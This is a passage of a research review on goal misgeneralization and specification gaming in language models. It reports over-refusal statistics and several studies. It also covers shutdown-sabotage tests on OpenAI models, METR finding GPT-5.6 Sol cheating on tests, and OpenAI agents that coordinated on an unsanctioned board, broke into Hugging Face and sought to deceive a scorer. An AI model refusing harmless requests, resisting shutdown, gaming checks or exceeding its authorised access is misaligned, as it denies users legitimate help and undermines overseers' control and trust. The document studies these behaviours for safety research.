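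*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that can look harmful. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of these prompts. Llama-3-8B, for instance, declined to create a website with "debatable content". The paper suggests that models that refuse often react to surface signs of risk instead of reasoning about what the user intends. This is plausible, but a more direct test would change the alarming words in a request while keeping its purpose the same.

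Over-refusal can be goal misgeneralization, since a model that refuses a harmless question usually has the skill to answer it. But if the raters' instructions favoured refusing anything close to a dangerous topic, the problem was the feedback. A company may also accept some needless refusals to be cautious, and then the behaviour is roughly what it intended.

### Inferring the rule from both errors

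Very different rules can produce the same error rate on harmful requests, or the same error rate on harmless ones. The table below gives an invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Alarming words appear in 80 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones.

| Learned rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 0 |
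| Refuse everything | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse if there are alarming words | 20 | 30 |
| Judge the purpose, refuse if in doubt | 2 | 30 |
| Judge the purpose, answer if in doubt | 20 | 2 |

The rule about alarming words looks the same as a cautious judgement of purpose if we measure only over-refusal, and the same as a lenient one if we measure only harmful answers. We can distinguish all five by measuring both rates.

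The two rates also help compare versions of a model. If one rate falls and the other rises, the developers may only have made the model stricter or more lenient. If both fall, the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones (r = -0.032). If the models differed only in strictness, those that refused more harmless requests should answer fewer harmful ones, so the result suggests that they also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. With so few models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

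Some evaluations now account for both errors. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, adds 15 prompts that every model should refuse, each run five times per model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that Claude models' low harmfulness scores came partly from their high rate of default refusals, and recommends interpreting the two measures together.

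### Recent error rates

Anthropic publishes two rates for its Claude models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. The first is how often a model responds harmlessly to single messages that clearly violate Anthropic's usage policy, and the second is how often it refuses benign requests on sensitive topics.

The first figure in the table below comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, and the rest come from outside summaries of later cards. The commentary *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety* gives the Opus 4.5 figures and the over-refusal rate for Opus 4.1. A digest of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 8*, gives the last two rows.

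| Model | Harmless responses to violating requests | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Anthropic changed its tests over time, so only the last two rows are closely comparable. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, needless refusals fell and harmful responses rose from 0.73% to 2.16%. Almost all of the rise came from a newly tested category, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. That gap raised the overall rate by only 1.4 points, so the category can have made up no more than about 7% of the test. The model's boundary between harmful and harmless requests had apparently shifted mainly on this topic, although the overall rates suggest a general move towards leniency.

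Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely refused benign requests but gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. These results don't show whether the cause was too little training data, a change in the feedback or a deliberate loosening of restrictions.

Outside tests with harder prompts give much higher over-refusal rates. In baseline results from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set designed to be difficult. They refused 59.7% to 98.4% of prompts in sets of harmful requests. The difference between XSTest and FalseReject is a good reason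 to name the test when quoting an over-refusal rate.

Some of these refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that companies use to check conversations and that can block them. On OR-Bench-Hard, a harder part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for about three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. This may help explain why Anthropic could describe Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

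Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers cautiously. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that classifiers will block some benign uses. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If so, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more lenient.

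### Skills that reach further than safety training

A language model gets most of its skills from pretraining on an enormous range of text. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and covers only the kinds of request its designers thought to include. A model can therefore have the skills to help with requests that its safety training never covered. Whether it refuses them depends on how well the refusals it learned generalize to new kinds of request.

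Refusals sometimes carry over well to new inputs, or else developers have covered those inputs directly. Mythos Preview's responses to violating requests differed little across seven languages, according to *Section 8*. All seven are widely spoken, so we can't infer much about rare languages from this result.

Results are less consistent when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 this way without its production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped most often with benign security tasks and with dual-use ones, which can serve attack or defence, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Sonnet 5 had moved the other way on similar coding tasks. Anthropic reports that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Both results look more like changes in strictness than improvements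 in telling malicious requests from benign ones.

Opus 5.5's refusals in ordinary chat were close to those of Opus 5, so its weak result as an agent might mean that refusals learned in chat don't fully carry over to agent work. The weak result could also reflect different tasks or a deliberate choice to help security workers. Testing the same requests in both settings would help separate these explanations.

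Classifiers can make up for gaps in a model's safety training, but they also make those gaps harder for outsiders to measure. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Opus 5 refused 69 of 97 prompts in one harmful set, and a classifier blocked another 18. An outside tester can't tell how many of those 18 the model would have refused without the classifier.

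## Fine-tuning experiments with data that fit two goals

Outsiders can't determine what a released assistant's training rewarded without seeing the raters' choices. In fine-tuning experiments, the researchers choose every training example, so they know which goals the data fit.

Such an experiment can show goal misgeneralization if at least two rules fit the training data and a later test separates them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this ambiguity formally. Training is ambiguous between its objective $U$ and another goal $\tilde{U}$ if

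$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde{U}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the collection of training conditions and $\Pi^*_\sigma$ is the set of best policies under condition $\sigma$. The paper proves that training may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ in new conditions.

Most of the experiments below train a model to copy example answers, without a reward, so a behaviour must also be absent from the examples to count as goal misgeneralization. If researchers train a model on rigged code and it writes rigged code, it has learned what they taught it, and the fault is in the specification. The result is evidence about how goals generalize only if the behaviour spreads to situations where training never encouraged it.

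### A user who is always right

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a set of training dialogues about finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. In some dialogues, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept only these dialogues, expanded the set to 1,000 and fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on them.

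In one training item, the user thinks that the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The target reply praises the user and then checks the answer by repeated division:

- 192 = 160 × 1 + 32
- 160 = 32 × 5 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 32, so the user is right. In an invented test item, the user thinks the GCD of 210 and 150 is 15. The divisions leave remainders of 60, 30 and 0, so the correct answer is 30.

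| Rule | Training item (user is right) | Test item (user is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the answer if it is correct | Confirms | Corrects the user |
| Always confirm the answer | Confirms | Confirms |

Azarbal and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems, other maths problems, and questions about capital cities and medicine. The effect was larger on other maths than on capitals or medicine. They counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly. Wichers and colleagues averaged at least five training runs and compared the result with a model whose training data included corrections of mistaken users.

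The model might still have lacked some of the skill it needed. The training item gives the verdict before the working, so a model that has learned this order must judge the user's answer before writing out any division. That may be too hard for such a small model, even if it can solve the problem when asked directly. But the model also became more agreeable on questions about capitals, which require no calculation, so missing skill can't be the whole explanation.

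The training data also contained flattery. The sample reply calls the user's reasoning "impeccable", although the user gave only an answer and no reasoning. Only the model's agreement with wrong answers therefore counts as misgeneralization.

Azarbal and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by adding a small number of examples in which the assistant rejects a wrong answer. Corrections of GCD answers protected the model on GCD problems, but corrections about capital cities did not. Similarly, varied demonstrations fixed the robot arms' behavior only for the parts of the instruction that they varied. These comparisons are imprecise, however, because the effect of training differed a lot from run to run.

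Wichers and colleagues ran a second experiment in which Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, scored restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with a list of the topics it mentioned. In training, every review that mentioned the ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. A model could therefore judge the text or rely partly on the word "ambiance". In the test, the researchers reversed the correlation, and the model was less accurate than one trained on reviews without the correlation.

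The experiment in which a model added points for a word on a list is clearer evidence that a model learned the wrong rule than the experiment with the agreeable maths assistant. It includes at least ten training runs. But the goal its model learned is less interesting, because adding points for a word is a shallow heuristic, whereas the maths assistant was also agreeable on topics that were not in its training data.

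### The same answers in a different context

The two experiments were part of a test of inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct," and leaves the training answers unchanged. The researchers then test the model without the instruction. Most such instructions made Gemma less likely to confirm wrong answers, and in the review experiment the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

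The idea is that a model has little to learn from an answer it would already have given. Wichers and colleagues sketch this as

$$\Delta T = k\,(T_{\text{answers}} - T_{\text{instructed}})$$

Here $T_{\text{answers}}$ is how strongly the training answers show a trait, and $T_{\text{instructed}}$ is how strongly the model before fine-tuning shows it when given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that remains without the instruction.

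As an invented example, suppose a trait starts at 10 on a scale of 100 and the training answers show it at 90. Ordinary training would raise it by 80. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 70, only 20 points are left to learn. With $k = 0.8$, the trait rises by 16 and ends at 26 in the test.

How strongly an instruction brought out the trait before fine-tuning only roughly predicted its success, with a correlation of 0.90 for the reviews but 0.57 for the maths. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in the maths instruction made it far less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly left the agreement as high as before, so Gemma seems to have learned flattery and agreement as partly separate behaviours.

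In a different paper of the same name, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used this method to select which of two traits a model learned. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When tested on general chat prompts, the model used both Spanish and capitals. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered the test prompts in English, and often in capitals. When the training prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

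Neither trait is wrong in itself, so this is a failure only if the designers wanted just one of them. It does show that what a model learns depends on more than the answers it is trained on. The training prompts with the Spanish instruction fit both "always use Spanish" and "use Spanish when told to", and the model learned something close to the narrower rule. The Spanish instruction also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, so the two traits were not perfectly separated. That side effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

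### Reading an explanation first

Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from ambiguous data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had not yet been trained as assistants and trained each on a different set of artificial documents about how the future assistant should behave. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same dialogues, which included statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

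The dialogues are consistent with either value, or with only a preference for certain cheeses. In tests on other subjects, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four seeds. Comparison models trained on the documents, but with general dialogues instead of the cheese ones, showed the values less strongly, so the cheese data contributed to the effect.

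The two copies' overall training differed because the documents gave each one a different interpretation of the data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which value a model would learn without such documents. It is better evidence that a language model's inductive biases depend partly on the text it was trained on, and that designers can change them.

Li and colleagues also tried this on a more serious problem, fine-tuning models on short, well-behaved conversations and testing them as company email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Such conversations don't establish what the model should do when good behaviour has a downside for it. With documents explaining the intended behaviour, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, conversations that included written reasoning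 reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. Training Qwen3-32B on many more of these conversations closed the gap, so the documents were not the only way to make the intended lesson clear.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

The most widely discussed case of unexpected generalization from fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on code with security holes. The models wrote insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

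Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect and added a new data set of answers about personal taste. For example, when asked about music, the assistant in the data says it likes "Out-of-tune recorder solos." The table lists the narrow training data they studied and the control data that did not cause emergent misalignment.

| Training answers that caused it | Control data that did not |
|---|---|
| Code with security holes | Secure code, or the insecure code framed as educational |
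| Solutions that cheat on a task | Similar solutions that don't cheat |
| Unpopular tastes in art, music and books | Popular tastes in the same subjects |

The educational control is the most informative, because the code has the same flaws. What changes is the apparent reason for writing it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore describe emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. In their account, every insecure example carries both a task and the persona of a malicious author, and the model has no way to tell which of them it should learn. They write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

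$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

where $p$ runs over the personas the model could adopt. Suppose that the malicious persona answers harmfully 90% of the time and the others never do. If fine-tuning raises that persona's probability from 1% to 20% on every prompt, harmful answers rise from 0.9% to 18%, even on subjects that the training data never mentioned. These numbers are invented, but they show how a narrow data set could have a broad but partial effect.

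To separate the task from the persona, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model once and identified the strongest single pattern of change in each adapted set of weights. They then restarted the fine-tuning and blocked learning along those patterns. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a small chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. These results show that learning the narrow task doesn't require broad misalignment. It is less clear whether the blocked patterns represent a persona, because a general tendency to give unwelcome answers might look the same.

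Inoculation also worked in all three emergent misalignment settings that Tan and colleagues tested. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction with similar wording, which didn't mention flawed code, had no such effect on the insecure-code model. But a test prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out misaligned answers from inoculated models, so the broader misalignment had apparently become tied to a context instead of disappearing.

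### Is emergent misalignment goal misgeneralization?

The insecure code is not goal misgeneralization, because every training example contained it. The hostile answers are harder to classify, because the data came only from coding tasks and it's unclear what the training feedback would have favoured elsewhere. If we imagine the malicious author answering questions about ethics, those answers would presumably be malicious too, and the fault would lie in the feedback. If we instead go by what the experimenters were trying to teach, which was to write flawed code and otherwise behave normally, the hostile answers are misgeneralization.

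The answer is clearer for the data on unpopular tastes, because liking bad recorder music is harmless. Hostility is not a plausible extension of those examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless perceives malign intent in them. It may also have learned to give whatever answer most people would dislike, which would fit the data equally well.

Even emergent misalignment is a weak example of a misgeneralized goal, because a model that answers harmfully only some of the time falls short of the near-perfect performance that Shah and colleagues require. It is better evidence that training on narrow data can produce broad traits than that a model has acquired one wrong goal and pursues it competently.

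Experiments on reward hacking also require separating what training rewarded from what generalized. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in text versions of simple gridworlds, where the visible reward left out part of what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden measure of the intended result. The models settled on strategies that produced reward early, before they had found safer ones. This is entirely specification gaming, as is the result from Wichers and colleagues, who trained a model on programs that return the value in a visible test case and found that it wrote similar programs for new problems.

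Three studies tested whether reward hacking spreads into other kinds of bad behaviour, and their results differ. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study, combined the company's real coding environments with training on artificial documents. It found strong and consistent emergent misalignment, according to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which used reinforcement learning alone. The model in this second study learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour otherwise changed very little. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training, and released their code and models.

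The artificial documents may explain part of the difference, because a model can learn from them what cheating implies about its character. The result from reinforcement learning alone is consistent with the model learning a narrower goal, "get the reward when it's easy to get". That goal still applies outside the training environments, but it is very different from general hostility.

### How far artificial data resemble ordinary training

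These experiments show that a model can learn a rule that no training example required, and that the surrounding context can change which rule it learns. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. Azarbal and colleagues point out that the bias in their data was obvious and a researcher who read the dialogues could have predicted the failure. In ordinary training data, most coincidences are weaker and harder to spot. Some users will be wrong and some assistants will correct them, so the data will usually include at least a few examples that distinguish the two rules.

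Researchers also usually train the model on the ambiguous data last, whereas a company may do a great deal of other training afterwards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that first trained on documents about misaligned AI. The documents made it behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and it did not appear in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. These findings suggest that some effects in small experiments may not last, although OpenAI calls them early negative results and they concern documents rather than example answers.

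Of these experiments, the one by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used the most ordinary data, a right-leaning collection of financial advice from Reddit. After they fine-tuned a model on these posts, its answers on unrelated political subjects also moved to the right. Blocking the strongest pattern of change more than halved this drift and improved the financial advice. The researchers chose a skewed collection, so we can't infer much about other data sets from the size of the drift. But people wrote the posts to give advice about money, and a company building a financial assistant could collect similar data without noticing the slant.

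## Language-model agents whose aims are disputed

When a commercial agent disables a shutdown script or breaks into a server, outsiders can often see what it did but not what its training rewarded. The same limit applies to released assistants.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. At least four explanations could fit this case. In the table, "scorer" means the program, model or person that assigns the reward for each attempt.

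| Explanation | Cause | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Training rewarded similar cheating | Training records show rewarded cheating, which becomes more common as training continues |
| Misgeneralized goal | Training rewarded honest work, but the model learned a goal such as "satisfy the scorer" | The behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the scorer, and training records show no reward for cheating |
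| Unclear instruction | The prompt left room for the act | People also disagree about what the prompt allows, and a clearer prompt stops the behaviour |
| Plain error | The model misunderstood a fact or made a slip | The mistakes follow no consistent aim and stop once someone corrects the model |

A goal such as "satisfy the scorer" is hard to classify because a model can learn it in two ways. If the scorer graded every training task correctly, satisfying it and doing the task properly always earned the same reward, and a model that learned to satisfy the scorer has a misgeneralized goal. But if models could fool some scorers, training directly favoured those that did, which is specification gaming.

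Even a few faulty training tasks could teach a language model the wrong goal. If 2% of tasks are impossible but have a scorer that accepts a fake solution, an honest agent can earn at most 98% of the available reward, while one that fakes solutions when necessary can earn all of it. The 2% of varied levels in CoinRun pushed the agent towards the intended goal, whereas these faulty tasks would favour the wrong one. Nobody has shown that 2% would be enough to make a language model learn it.

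### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

The best-known controlled test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down, which would prevent it from finishing. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

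When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted shutdown, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the prompt contained two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown. The Palisade team then tried four clearer versions that told the model to accept a shutdown even if the task was incomplete. The strongest added that this had priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's models still often resisted. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite a clearer instruction to accept it.

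Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths questions one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The third question came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. The table shows the results from the team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs per condition.

| Instructions about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
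|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| None in advance, and shutdown comes only after the answers are in | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next question as non-compliance, including attempts to save the answers or submit them early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's, which count only successful sabotage.

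The team also gave o3 and o4-mini the instructions with clear precedence, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. This result is still compatible with a true avoidance rate of up to about 0.6%.

Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority. This explains Gemini's results well but is less convincing for OpenAI's models, because Palisade's strongest prompt also said which instruction took priority. In DeepMind's tests, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own. One difference is that DeepMind's prompt told the model to keep requesting questions, which helps a model that doesn't know how to comply. But confusion about which command to use does not fully explain why a model would rewrite a shutdown script.

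The models were therefore very sensitive to wording, but their instructions may still have been clear. A survey could help to check this. If nearly everyone who read Palisade's strongest prompt said that the model should accept the shutdown, the instruction was clear enough and the model failed to follow it.

### Survival, finishing the task or a better score

Palisade also looked for signs that the models were trying to survive. A warning that a model would "never run again" after the shutdown increased resistance in every model tested. Replacing "yourself" with "the machine" in the request to allow shutdown reduced resistance only in o3. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably recognized the warning as fiction. In the DeepMind test, the threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect once the instructions were clear, which counts against a strong survival drive.

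A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* proposed that these models act as if a hidden scorer will judge them at the end of every task. The commenter rewrote the prompt to say that the model would earn points for accepting a shutdown and could no longer earn any for the maths. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini avoided shutdown in 0 of 100 runs each, and codex-mini in 1 of 100. Adding a "never run again" warning left the rates between 0 and 2%.

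These results fit a goal of satisfying the scorer, but they don't establish that the models have one. The comment's author also clarified how to submit answers, and developed the prompt by repeatedly testing two of the same models. The DeepMind prompt worked equally well, apparently just by making the order of priority clear. One could test whether points matter in themselves by awarding them for finishing the maths while the user clearly asks for a shutdown. A model that puts the score first should resist the shutdown.

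One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive, explains much of the behaviour. The two groups still disagree about how reassuring this is. A critic commenting on the DeepMind post argued that a clear instruction can outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them. On this view, a future agent might avoid shutdown whenever nobody thought to forbid it. The experiments can't rule this out, but they don't show that the models have any aim beyond the current task.

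The behaviour also wasn't universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the tested models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

Unclear instructions are therefore the best explanation for Gemini's behaviour, while a misgeneralized goal of finishing the task remains plausible for OpenAI's models. Their behaviour would instead be specification gaming if training had rewarded them for getting round similar interruptions. Some runs probably also involved plain error. Gemini sometimes took no action because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown, and codex-mini seemed confused by the set-up.

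### Changing what a model believes about the scorer

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this problem to CoinRun. To separate two goals, they changed a language model's beliefs about what the scorer rewards, rather than moving a coin.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI fine-tuned models on artificial documents describing a scorer whose preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how often each model did what the scorer supposedly preferred. According to Apollo's abstract, they did this with saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the scorer on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on.

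This experiment is better evidence of a scorer-directed goal than the shutdown tests, because the researchers manipulated the relevant belief. It is weaker evidence about the released o3, because the tested model lacked safety training. It also doesn't show how the goal arose. A model could have learned to follow the scorer from correct rewards or from tasks that rewarded cheating.

"Satisfy the scorer" may also be too precise a description. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible. For example, a model that wanted developers to keep using it might also try to satisfy the scorer in most tests.

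### A time horizon that depends on cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found scorer-directed behaviour while estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

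| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. This also matters for goal misgeneralization, because the stricter definition requires that the model be able to do the intended task. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reflects what it was pursuing if it could have solved the tasks honestly, but may have been a last resort if it couldn't. Counting each cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task, which nobody has shown.

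Unclear instructions could explain some of the cheating, since METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. METR defines cheating to include both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. An unclear prompt might explain why a model exploited a bug that the prompt never mentioned, but not why it used a forbidden strategy. To distinguish specification gaming from a misgeneralized goal, one would need to know how OpenAI's training scorers scored the same tricks.

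### What the agents were after at Hugging Face

The largest incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions said that other methods would fail. Most of the agents were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

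OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

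Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says they looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues reach a somewhat different conclusion, that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several.

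| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Information about the scorer was labeled the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The labels alone don't settle what the agents were aiming for, since most agents had both reasons and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

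A better argument for their conclusion is that the agents no longer needed the flags, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution or erase evidence of having seen the flag.

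OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. The agents instead spent days trying to deceive a scorer they wrongly believed existed. This behavior is hard to explain as a search for answers, but it closely fits a goal of satisfying the scorer.

### Gaming, misgeneralization or both

OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, and its training records support that description. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no function for this. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

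OpenAI also found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that agents probed their environment outside permitted bounds more often as one of those runs progressed. This pattern would be expected from specification gaming. The attack on Hugging Face was more extreme than either example, but a scorer that checked only the final flag would have rewarded any successful cheat, however the agent achieved it.

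The message board is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It believes the models first used improvised channels because they generalized from this training, where cooperation was useful. If so, the original feedback was correct, and the models applied what they had learned where nobody intended them to. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the behaviour, and serious cases of unauthorized communication became much more common. The behaviour may therefore have begun as goal misgeneralization and continued as specification gaming.

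The agents seem to have pursued the group's success as well as their own, since a simple desire for a high score doesn't explain everything they did for each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give other agents information about the scorer. Most of these agents had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to such an experiment only after others pressured it. Another removed a device it had built to report on the scorer, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

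Unclear instructions explain little of the attack. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond the task, and one noted that the user "only authorizes target server". The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

However, OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products. This preliminary result shows that instructions can restrain the behaviour, but not that the original prompt was ambiguous, because a model may knowingly break a limit in one context and respect it in another. The comparison also changed the software along with the prompt, so adding only a sentence about permitted targets would be a cleaner test.

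The agents made many plain errors, such as believing in a check that didn't exist. Some also hoped that Hugging Face hosted the scorer or the programs they were attacking. These mistakes affected where the agents looked and what they tried, but they don't explain why agents that knew they were outside the task continued.

### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

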